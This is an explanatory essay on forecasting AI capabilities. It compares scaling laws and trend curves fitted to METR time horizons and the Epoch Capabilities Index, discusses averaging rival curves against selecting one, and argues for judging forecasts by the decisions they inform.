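# Combining rival trend models in AI capability forecasts, and judging forecasts by their value to decisions

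## Trend models, forecasts and the two questions

AI capability forecasting is the practice of estimating how well future AI systems will perform and when they will reach a given level. Much of it relies on trend models, which are formulas that relate performance to time, computing power ("compute"), data or model size. Each formula has a few adjustable numbers, called parameters. Forecasters choose the parameters that best fit past results, then extend the curve beyond those results. The method is appealing largely because it needs no theory of why AI improves. Its main difficulty is that several formulas can fit the same results about equally well but produce very different forecasts.

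A forecaster in that position can pick one curve or mix several, giving more weight to those that the data support. The first question is whether the mixture forecasts better than the best single curve. The second is whether to judge forecasts by their average accuracy or by the decisions they lead to. For someone ordering chips two years ahead, the forecast that is more accurate on average may not be the one that leads to the better decision.

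### What forecasters extrapolate

Loss is the measure closest to the training process. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. A trend model whose input is a resource such as training compute is called a scaling law. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its successive models after pretraining, the initial text-predicting stage, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a shared measure for the industry. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the release but pointed out that loss misses a lot. It differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training.

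Most users care about what a model can do, so forecasters use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks scored from 0 to 100%. A plot of scores against release dates is easy to read, but scores soon approach 100%, after which the plot can show little further progress. Two newer measures are meant to avoid this limit.

One is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced at METR, an organisation in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the AI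 model six times on every task and fits a curve for the probability of success p on a task of length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives one half. The tasks are self-contained and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any two-hour office task.

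*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Stronger models have appeared since, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported in November that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

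The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give every AI model m a capability C, every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the S-shaped logistic function. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can then share a scale without having taken the same tests, provided that other models link the tests they did take. The index is a rescaled version of C, and Epoch AI publishes curves that turn an index value back into an expected score on each benchmark.

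Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 on the index, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the OpenAI model's overall score of 166 into 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models at the top of the index on Epoch's own work, and neither met Epoch's standard for an employee. A correct forecast of the index could therefore still mislead someone who needs to know how much useful work AI will do.

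### The curves

Most trend models that forecasters use have one of six shapes. In the table, y is the quantity to forecast, x is a resource, t is time, and the other letters are parameters.

| Curve | Formula | Behaviour beyond the data |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | y = a·x^(−b) + c | Falls towards c, ever more slowly |
| Straight line | y = a + b·t | Adds the same amount every year |
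| Exponential | y = a·e^(b·t) | Doubles every (ln 2)/b years |
| Quadratic | y = a + b·t + c·t² | Yearly gain grows if c > 0; shrinks and turns negative if c < 0 |
| S-curve | y = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | Levels off at K, having passed K/2 at t₀ |
| Hyperbola | y = a / (T − t) | Each doubling takes half as long as the last; infinite at date T |

The power law is the standard form for loss. Its floor, c, is the loss that would remain however much of the resource developers added, and the rest, y − c, is the excess loss. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) derives the formula from the single assumption that excess loss plotted against the resource on logarithmic axes has a constant slope, −b. Ten times the resource then multiplies excess loss by 10^(−b), and halving excess loss takes 2^(1/b) times the resource. With b = 0.1, a tenfold increase removes about a fifth of the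 excess loss, and halving it takes 1,024 times the resource, so a small error in b matters a lot to anyone budgeting for compute. The law holds only over a limited range. With very little data, loss stays on a plateau, and near the floor the decline flattens again.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) give a common version with two resources, N parameters in the AI model and D tokens (pieces of text) in its training data: L = a/N^α + b/D^β + e. For benchmarks, they replace the power law with an S-curve. An error rate E must stay between 0 and 1, so they assume its log-odds, ln(E/(1 − E)), change linearly with the logarithm of compute.

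The shape of a trend over time depends partly on the scale used to measure progress. Ho and colleagues found that the capability (C) of the best models rose linearly, by 0.55 units a year, and that time horizon tracks capability through the formula exp(3.69·C − 4.58). Together, these findings imply that the time horizon grows exponentially, multiplying by about 7.6 each year and doubling roughly every four months. The same models' progress can therefore be described as linear or exponential. Equal steps on a logarithmic time-horizon axis are also not necessarily equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though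 both are tenfold increases. A burst of growth in the time horizon may partly reflect models crossing a range where difficulty rises slowly.

METR prefers the exponential for its own trend. It fitted the data on models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR rejects the S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it is much weaker evidence that no ceiling exists.

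### Noise, parameters and the choice of curve

An extrapolation can miss because the measurements were off, because the right curve had the wrong parameters, or because the curve was wrong.

Measurement noise is large for the best models. METR's 95% confidence interval around the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66, as Timothy B. Lee reports, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left little to set an upper bound on its ability. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks beyond the latest models. The times humans need for the tasks are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet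 the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope. METR might have introduced such an error by hiring stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

Parameter uncertainty remains even when everyone agrees on the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues estimate a slope of 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The effect of that uncertainty grows over a three-year forecast. Their line implies a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Zhao and Ren describe the same widening for scaling laws, where an error in the exponent matters more as the logarithmic distance between the forecast and the largest trial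 run increases.

Both intervals assume that the chosen type of curve is correct. The range of 2.6 to 30 weeks therefore doesn't account for the chance that capability follows an S-curve and levels off. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive because it leaves out whatever drives the trend. More data of the same kind will usually narrow the parameter estimates, but it may do little to show which of two curves is right if they diverge only later.

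A careful forecast therefore gives a predictive distribution: a probability for every possible value of the quantity, instead of one number. For a single trend model with parameters θ it is

p(y | data) = ∫ p(y | θ) · p(θ | data) dθ.

The first factor describes the noise around the curve, and the second describes the uncertainty about its parameters. To account for uncertainty about which curve to use, a forecaster computes such a distribution for each trend model and averages these distributions, using weights that sum to one.

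Forecasters usually test a method with a backtest, fitting the trend model to data up to some past date and scoring it on what came later. Epoch AI's list of scores allows a rough backtest. A straight line through OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6 in September 2024) and GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1 in December 2025) rises 14.8 points a year. Extended to June 2026, it gives 162.4, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. Extended to November, it gives 168.6, more than five points below Claude Fable 5.2's score. Even this test makes the line look more accurate than it should, because Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results arrive. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, scored 161 in that list and 162 in Jaeho Lee's later breakdown. A strict backtest would use the scores as they stood in December 2025.

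Backtests often compare a mixture with the "best single trend", which can mean either the trend model a forecaster would have chosen in advance by a stated criterion, such as the closest fit to the data so far, or the one that proved best in hindsight. A forecaster could have identified only the first at the time. The second is a much harder standard to beat, because the probability a mixture gives to any one outcome is a weighted average of its members' probabilities and cannot exceed the highest of them. Over many outcomes, a mixture can still beat every single trend if different trends do best on different outcomes.

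### Three trends for compute demand

A small example makes the link between the two questions easier to see. Its numbers are invented. A company wants to know how much compute its customers will need in two years, as a multiple of what they need today. It has three trend models that fit past demand about equally well:

| Trend | Demand in two years | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Levelling off (an S-curve) | 3 times today's | about 15 months |
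| Steady (an exponential) | 8 times today's | 8 months |
| Accelerating (a quadratic in the logarithm of demand) | 20 times today's | about 5½ months |

Suppose the company gives the steady trend a weight of one half and each of the others a quarter, and ignores the noise around each number. Suppose also that it should reserve a second site if the chance of demand above ten times today's exceeds 20%. This decision threshold depends on what the reservation and a shortage would each cost. The chance is zero under the steady trend alone and 25% under the mixture, so the company reserves the site only if it uses the mixture. Yet the mixture's median is 8, the same as the steady forecast, so scoring the two by the absolute error of their medians would show no difference, whatever demand turned out to be.

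A forecast can just as easily score better on a measure of accuracy without improving a decision. If the weights are right, replacing 8 with the mixture's mean, 9.75, cuts the average squared error from 42.25 to about 39.2. (It also raises the average absolute error from 4.25 to about 5.1, so whether the new forecast is more accurate depends on the measure.) But if a company is only choosing whether to expand, and expansion is profitable whenever demand is more than twice today's, it will expand under all three trends, so the lower squared error is worth nothing to it.

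A forecast can change a decision without improving it. Reserving the second site was wise only if demand passes ten times its starting level in more than a fifth of such cases. The two medians have identical errors, so comparing their errors cannot show whether it does.

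## Why several curves fit the same record

Two invented power laws show how curves that agree on the record come apart beyond it. Both describe the loss of training runs that use between 1 and 100 units of compute:

A: y = 3·x^(−0.1)

B: y = 2.03·x^(−0.174) + 1

Curve A has no floor and falls slowly, while curve B falls faster towards a floor of 1. Between 1 and 100 units of compute, they never differ by more than about 1%. If the loss of each run varied by 2% at random, ten runs would rarely show which curve was right. At 30,000 units, 300 times the largest run, A gives a loss of 1.07 and B gives 1.34. The gap is much larger in compute, since A reaches 1.34 with about 3,200 units, roughly a ninth of what B needs.

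The curves fit the same data because a larger exponent can offset a higher floor. Raising the floor leaves less excess loss, so that excess must shrink by a larger fraction for the curve to pass through the same points. Runs close to the floor would distinguish the curves, but nobody has done them yet. Zhao and Ren note that estimating the floor adds uncertainty that is tied to the estimates of the other two parameters. A forecaster who fixes the floor in advance, as they do in their illustration, gets a narrower uncertainty band than the data justify.

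### How uncertainty grows with distance

A straight line shows how quickly forecasts become less certain with distance. Suppose a forecaster fits one to n observations, each with random noise of standard deviation s. The standard error of the line at a point x* is

s · √(1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

where x̄ is the average of the observed x values. The first term under the root comes from uncertainty about the line's overall level. The second comes from uncertainty about its slope, and it grows with the distance from the centre of the data. For a scaling law, x is the logarithm of compute, so going from 100 units to 10,000 is as far as going from 1 to 100.

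The formula also shows why a short record is such a handicap. Doubling the number of observations over the same range roughly doubles the sum in the denominator, but spreading the original number over twice the range quadruples it.

An extra parameter makes the problem much worse. These are the standard errors for ten evenly spaced observations, as multiples of s:

| Where the forecast lies | Straight line | Quadratic |
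|---|---|---|
| Middle of the data | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Edge of the data | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Half the data's range beyond the edge | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| The data's full range beyond the edge | 1.5 | 7.7 |

The last row shows the case of a forecaster with two years of data who looks two years ahead. Within the data, the quadratic adds little error, so it is hard to reject. Two years past the data, its standard error is five times that of the line. The line's smaller error is reassuring only if progress follows a straight line, and the same ten observations are also consistent with considerable curvature.

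### One formula, very different forecasts

The trade-off between floor and exponent also affects the formula that developers use most. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much it matters. They studied the two-resource law L = a/N^α + b/D^β + e, which has five parameters. The usual way to fit it comes from DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla model. For each training run, the forecaster takes z, the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and the observed loss, and applies the Huber function:

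H(z) = z²/2 if |z| ≤ 0.001, and 0.001·(|z| − 0.0005) otherwise.

The fitting loss is the average of H over all runs, and the best fit has the lowest loss. Once an error exceeds about 0.1%, H grows in proportion to the error instead of its square, so a few odd runs can't change the curve much. A search that only moves downhill can get stuck before it reaches the lowest fitting loss, so the usual procedure starts a search from every point on a grid of parameter values and keeps the best result, though a better one may exist.

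Mlodozeniec and Frei ran this procedure from 3,125 starting points on each of four real datasets: 149 runs from Apple, 81 from the open Delphi suite, 123 from Chinchilla and 133 from Meta's Llama 3. They then searched for other parameter values whose fitting loss was no higher than the one the procedure had reached. Among these, they looked for the two fits that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest training compute, with 20 tokens of data for each parameter of the AI model. For Delphi, this 300-fold extrapolation is larger than the range of compute the runs cover, which is about 110-fold.

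Every fit they found this way matches the data at least as well as the standard one. Yet to reach the same target loss, the most pessimistic fit needs between 14 and 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic, depending on the dataset. Anyone budgeting for compute has to account for that gap, even though the differences in loss are smaller. If excess loss falls as compute to the power −0.1, a 14-fold gap in compute corresponds to a 30% gap in excess loss, and a 146-fold gap to about 65%.

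Part of the spread comes from poor optimisation. The standard fits had a loss between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. Better fits would have set a lower ceiling on the loss allowed for rival curves, so fewer curves would have qualified. Finer grids of starting points usually narrowed the range of forecasts, though on the Llama 3 data a grid of 32 points did better than one of 3,125. But the search for extreme fits was also incomplete, and a full search under the same ceiling could have widened the range but not narrowed it.

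Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a method that provably finds the true minimum. They rewrite the formula so that raising any parameter raises the predicted loss for every run in the data. Within any box of parameter values, the predictions are then lowest when every parameter is at its lowest value and highest when every parameter is at its highest. These two extremes limit how well any fit inside the box can do. The method discards boxes that can't beat the best fit so far and splits the rest until it has located the minimum. A variant finds the full range of forecasts among near-optimal fits. It takes under a minute for each end of the range with three parameters, but with five it exceeded their computing budget at the precision needed, so the results on real data come from an ordinary search.

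Mlodozeniec and Frei could therefore rule out poor optimisation only in a synthetic case, with ten runs, 2% noise and the three-parameter law y = a·x^(−b) + c. Two fits, both within 1% of the lowest possible fitting loss, differed 74.6-fold in compute at 300 times the largest run. The case is not typical, because they designed the underlying curve, two power laws joined at a kink, to allow several good fits. It shows that the ambiguity can remain even with near-perfect optimisation, but not how often it does.

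All of these fits use the same formula, so none of the spread comes from choosing between curves of different shapes. The synthetic case also shows how much that choice can add. At 300 times the largest run, every fit within 1% of the best predicts a loss between 0.120 and 0.239. The formula that generated the data gives about 0.045 at that point, which is outside the range because its curve has a different shape. The best fit missed the data points by about 6% on average, three times the noise, so a forecaster who had repeated some runs to measure the noise could have noticed the poor fit.

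Some decisions depend less on the details of the fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei cite a 2025 study by Schaeffer and colleagues, which found that Chinchilla's recommended ratio of data to parameters holds up fairly well despite other discrepancies in the fitting. A developer dividing a fixed budget between data and model size may therefore have a more reliable guide than one predicting the loss of a run 300 times larger.

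### Four shapes for METR's trend

Forecasts of the time horizon do involve a choice between shapes. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four of them to METR's task results with a Bayesian item response model. Models of this kind come from educational testing, where they estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. The probability that an AI model solves a task is

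σ(α·(θ − δ)),

where θ is the AI model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and α is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a formula of the same form.

Moss assumed that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need for it, plus a random term, because tasks of equal length are not equally hard. The random term turned out to be so large that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. Moss modeled ability as depending on the AI model's release date, with some random variation between models, and tried four curves for this trend: a straight line, which makes the time horizon grow exponentially; a quadratic, which makes it grow faster than exponentially; a power law, which allows either faster or slower growth; and an S-curve with a ceiling.

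Moss compared the four shapes using leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model predicts each observation when fitted to all the others. A model's score is the sum of the log probabilities it assigns to the held-out observations. The four scores differed by at most about six points. It is debatable whether that gap is negligible. Taken literally, six points means that one shape gave the observations about 400 times the probability that another did. But the gap shrank to about three points when Moss added METR's older AI models, and a real difference should normally grow with more data.

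There is a more basic reason not to lean on these scores. An observation left out of the fit still has neighbours from the same period in it. The score therefore measures how well a curve fills gaps in the record, whereas a forecaster needs to know how well it continues past the end. (Backtests address that directly, with problems of their own.)

The forecasts were far apart. These are the mean dates at which each trend reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% credible intervals, which contain 95% of the probability after seeing the data:

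| Trend in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

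Moss took the figure of 125 years from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as a possible threshold for an AI that automates coding. The straight line and the quadratic reach the one-month horizon 10 months apart and the 125-year horizon 31 months apart. Moss also tried a hyperbola, but the estimated date at which it becomes infinite hardly moved from the prior (the probabilities assumed before seeing the data), so the data contained almost no information about that date. The forecast therefore depends in large part on how much prior weight is given to acceleration.

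The intervals in the table are probably too narrow. Without the raw data, Moss treated the human times as exact. Moss also did not test how sensitive the results were to the priors.

METR's staff welcomed the analysis but disputed parts of it. One pointed out that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and guessed that the straight line and a power law close to it would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four shapes to the full record. The scores stayed close, but the older models put a visible kink in the trend that no single smooth curve fit well. Moss preferred to leave them out, doubting that such old data are useful for a forecast. That is reasonable, but it shortens the record. The older results also come partly from a different set of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it concluded that the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty and so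 reflected a slightly different trend.

The other dispute concerned the 80% time horizon. Moss had argued that METR's figures were about ten times too high because they described tasks of typical difficulty for their length. When tasks of a given length are chosen at random, the hardest lower the average success rate by more than the easiest raise it. The METR researcher replied that METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length, so its figures are closer to the random-task definition. For one recent model, METR's figure was 42 minutes, while Moss's analysis gave about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones. Moss conceded that METR was not measuring typical tasks but did not accept that it was measuring random ones.

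A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, not a tenth as long. He suspected that the results differed because some tasks' human times are only estimates, which made difficulty look more erratic in Moss's model than it is. By his count, only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them. The claim of a tenfold error therefore looks doubtful, and such an error would affect forecast dates less than the shape of the curve does. Switching from typical to random tasks delays the 125-year horizon at 80% success by 10 months under the quadratic and by 20 months under the straight line.

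### Where better data would have to come from

More observations at the top of the range would best distinguish the curves, but METR's tasks are least informative there. In March, METR (2026) examined how much its estimates depend on modelling choices, using a set of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. For recent AI models, fitting other reasonable curves relating success to task length lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

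When METR replaced every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its score had improved. The failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve of success against task length shallow, and without them it dropped more steeply. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the set, cut the same model's horizon to about 7 hours, mainly because it had done very well on a handful of them. Estimates like these are the latest points on the trend, where a single point most affects whether the trend curve bends. The Decoder reported that METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours also covers extrapolations from them.

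A forecast of a 125-year horizon also needs a second extrapolation, from ability to the time tasks take humans. Nguyen and Fithian, who re-estimated METR's horizons, showed that the data can settle the shape of the relation between task length and difficulty within the range they cover. A flexible curve beat the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy on held-out tasks, though not always by a statistically clear margin. That comparison drew on 228 tasks, whereas the trend over time rests on a few dozen AI models. There are no tasks beyond 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why the relation should stay roughly straight there. If difficulty levelled off for longer tasks, the horizon could rise sharply even if the trend in ability stayed the same.

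Forecasters could try to escape the short calendar record by relating capability to training compute, which varies a great deal between AI models. The public data hardly allow it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the evidence on 62 AI systems up to August 2026:

| Systems in the audit | Total | With a training compute estimate | With a METR time horizon |
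|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 |

Only seven systems had both, and all seven were closed, meaning that the public cannot download their parameters. A power law with a floor would have three parameters to estimate from those seven points. The gaps are not random, because they depend on what companies disclose. No closed system in the sample released in 2026 had a compute estimate. Costa chose the systems for this analysis and did not attempt a complete list, so the exact counts matter less than the pattern.

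Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%, came from METR's programme. Those results share tasks and methods, so an error in either could affect them all, and more results from the same programme would not reveal it. Splicing METR's old and new series together without adjustment could also make the change of tasks look like acceleration. Across seven systems with horizons from both versions of the task set, a tenfold difference under the old version corresponds to about a 16-fold difference under the new one. With only seven systems, the size of the effect is uncertain, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems.

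Newer evidence favours acceleration. Moss's data ended with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data. Its main estimate, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the speed-up since October 2025 is 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a steady trend with one sudden jump could still fit Anthropic's public models alone, but it doesn't fit once the unreleased models are included.

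This is good evidence against a single unchanging exponential, at least for one company. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the analysis fully. A quadratic, a hyperbola and a lasting switch to a faster exponential could all produce a speed-up of this size, and they differ mainly in what happens next.

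## Choosing one trend and what happened next

A forecaster with several plausible curves can choose one by a stated rule and drop the rest. Others can then repeat the choice, extend the curve and measure its error when the forecast date arrives. Errors in a weighted mixture are harder to learn from because they may come from the weights or from any of the curves.

Selection can also keep bad curves out of the forecast. Suppose one curve puts compute demand at 8 times today's level, while a hyperbola close to the date at which it becomes infinite puts it at 1,000 times. Giving the hyperbola a weight of just 5% raises the average forecast from 8 to about 58. The median stays at 8, so the damage depends on which number the forecaster reports. Selection prevents this only if the forecaster has a good rule for recognising the bad curve before the outcome arrives.

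### Rules for choosing a curve

The simplest rule is to choose the curve with the lowest in-sample error, which is the error on the data used to fit it. This is usually measured by the mean squared error, RSS/n, where RSS is the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the data, and n is the number of observations. Adding parameters to a curve never raises this error. For example, a quadratic includes every straight line as a special case, so the best quadratic fits the data at least as well as the best line, even when the true trend is straight.

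Information criteria add a charge for each parameter. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the curve has k parameters, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria are, up to a constant,

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n),

and the curve with the lowest value wins. With 16 observations, one more parameter pays for itself if it cuts RSS by about 12% under AIC, or 16% under BIC. Both formulas treat the observations as independent, which is doubtful when several of them are successive versions of one company's AI model. Neither formula contains the forecast date, so a curve gets the same score whether the forecaster extends it by a month or by ten years.

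An expanding-window backtest is closer to the real task. The forecaster fits each curve to the earliest few observations, scores the curve's predictions of later ones, then adds the next observation and repeats. The usual score is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared prediction error.

There is little to average, because two years of data contain only four six-month periods that don't overlap, however many times the window moves. Picking the curve with the lowest measured error also makes that curve look more accurate than it is. If eight curves were equally accurate and their measured errors differed only by independent chance, the lowest measured error would on average be 1.4 standard deviations below the true error.

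### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, applies this kind of backtest to eight curves. The slowest-growing is a single straight line and the fastest is a hyperbola. Between them are

- two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) and one for all others;
- a line with at most one bend, which BIC decides whether to include;
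- a line with a logarithmic correction, y = a + t·(b + c·ln t);
- a quadratic, a power law and an exponential, all constrained so that they cannot slow down.

None of the eight has a ceiling, so the test could not have favoured a plateau.

Epoch tested the curves on four measures: its own Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, which gives an AI model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Before comparing the curves, it chose the average error over the following six months as its main score. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which interpolates between releases so that a burst of releases does not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

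The separate lines did best on three measures, where reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Epoch suggests this is because recent training has not focused on WeirdML's restricted conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

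To test how secure each win was, Epoch removed some observations and ranked the curves again. It dropped one AI model at a time from data organised by release, and a continuous tenth of the record from daily data. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. This standard is easy to meet with 20 observations or fewer, because a curve then needs to beat the winner only once. On each of the three measures, several accelerating curves came close to the winner, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a growth rate.

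The separate lines also benefited from hindsight. The index backtest starts from data up to June 2024, and OpenAI released the first reasoning models that September, so nobody forecasting in June could have known that a second line would be needed. The backtest excludes later scores from each fit, but the analysts who chose the curves had already seen the break. The date of the break is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, with growth of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after.

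### The index after April

Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that scores were rising by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. It also published a 90% prediction interval for the score of the next record-setting model, assuming a linear trend. For 12 November, the interval ran from 164.5 to 174.05. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, just below the upper limit.

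A stricter test uses only what came before the April study. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, 16 AI models set a record in Epoch's September table. Fitting three of the eight curves to those 16 scores gives the following results, where the forecasts for the separate lines extend the reasoning line:

| Curve | In-sample RMSE | BIC | June 2026 | 1 September | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
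| Separate lines | 1.0 | 10 | 161 | 164 | 167 |
| Quadratic | 2.3 | 35 | 165 | 171 | 175 |
| One straight line | 3.1 | 42 | 160 | 163 | 166 |
| Actual record | | | 162 | 162 | 174 |

The separate lines have much lower in-sample error and BIC than the other two trends, and they were also the closest in June. By 1 September no AI model had beaten June's record, and the quadratic was more than eight points too high. A forecaster would have had good reason to discard it then. Ten weeks later the quadratic was about one point off, and the separate lines were seven points too low.

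One release doesn't show that the quadratic was right, since it had fitted the record poorly and had just been well above it for a summer. Epoch also revises old scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives 159 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5, while the September table gives 161.6 and 162.5. Revisions of that size could change the order of the curves in June, but not in November.

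Estimates of the trend in time horizons are no steadier. METR reported that its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it enlarged its task set in January 2026. This raised the implied growth rate from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year, even though the two estimates rely on much of the same data.

The two measures can also disagree about a single release. In May 2026, METR's estimate of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview led many people to see a break in the trend. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was not far off trend on Epoch's broader index. A forecaster choosing a curve that month could have concluded either that progress was accelerating or that it wasn't, depending on which chart they used.

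### A forecast whose date has passed

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score, then used the one they selected to make a dated forecast. Each method started from either an AI model's training compute or its release date. Two predicted the score directly with an S-curve. The other four used a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then an S-curve to convert that measure into a score.

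One general measure was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark results that accounts for most of the differences between AI models. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 AI models by release date into four groups. They fitted each route to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. These are the errors for the best models of each period, averaged over six benchmarks scored from 0 to 1:

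| Route | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the benchmark | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The most accurate route went from release date through PC-1. Pimpale and colleagues instead forecast with the second-best, from release date through Elo, because nearly every leading model had a public Elo rating, while many lacked the benchmark scores that PC-1 needs. This choice was sensible because the gap was only 1.3 percentage points, and the test included so few leading models that the order of the top two routes could easily be due to chance.

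The ranking also depended on which models the comparison included. In a separate comparison of all the models instead of only the best ones, release date was the worst single predictor, with an error of 0.146 against 0.102 for compute. A forecaster can use the date to estimate roughly how good the best model will be, but it is much less useful for predicting how good a particular release will be, since companies release weak models too.

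Their main forecast was for scores in January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software-development problems that people have checked. They predicted that AI models would score 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best scaffolds available. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists the scores developers reported in December 2025: 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 80.0% for GPT-5.2 and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

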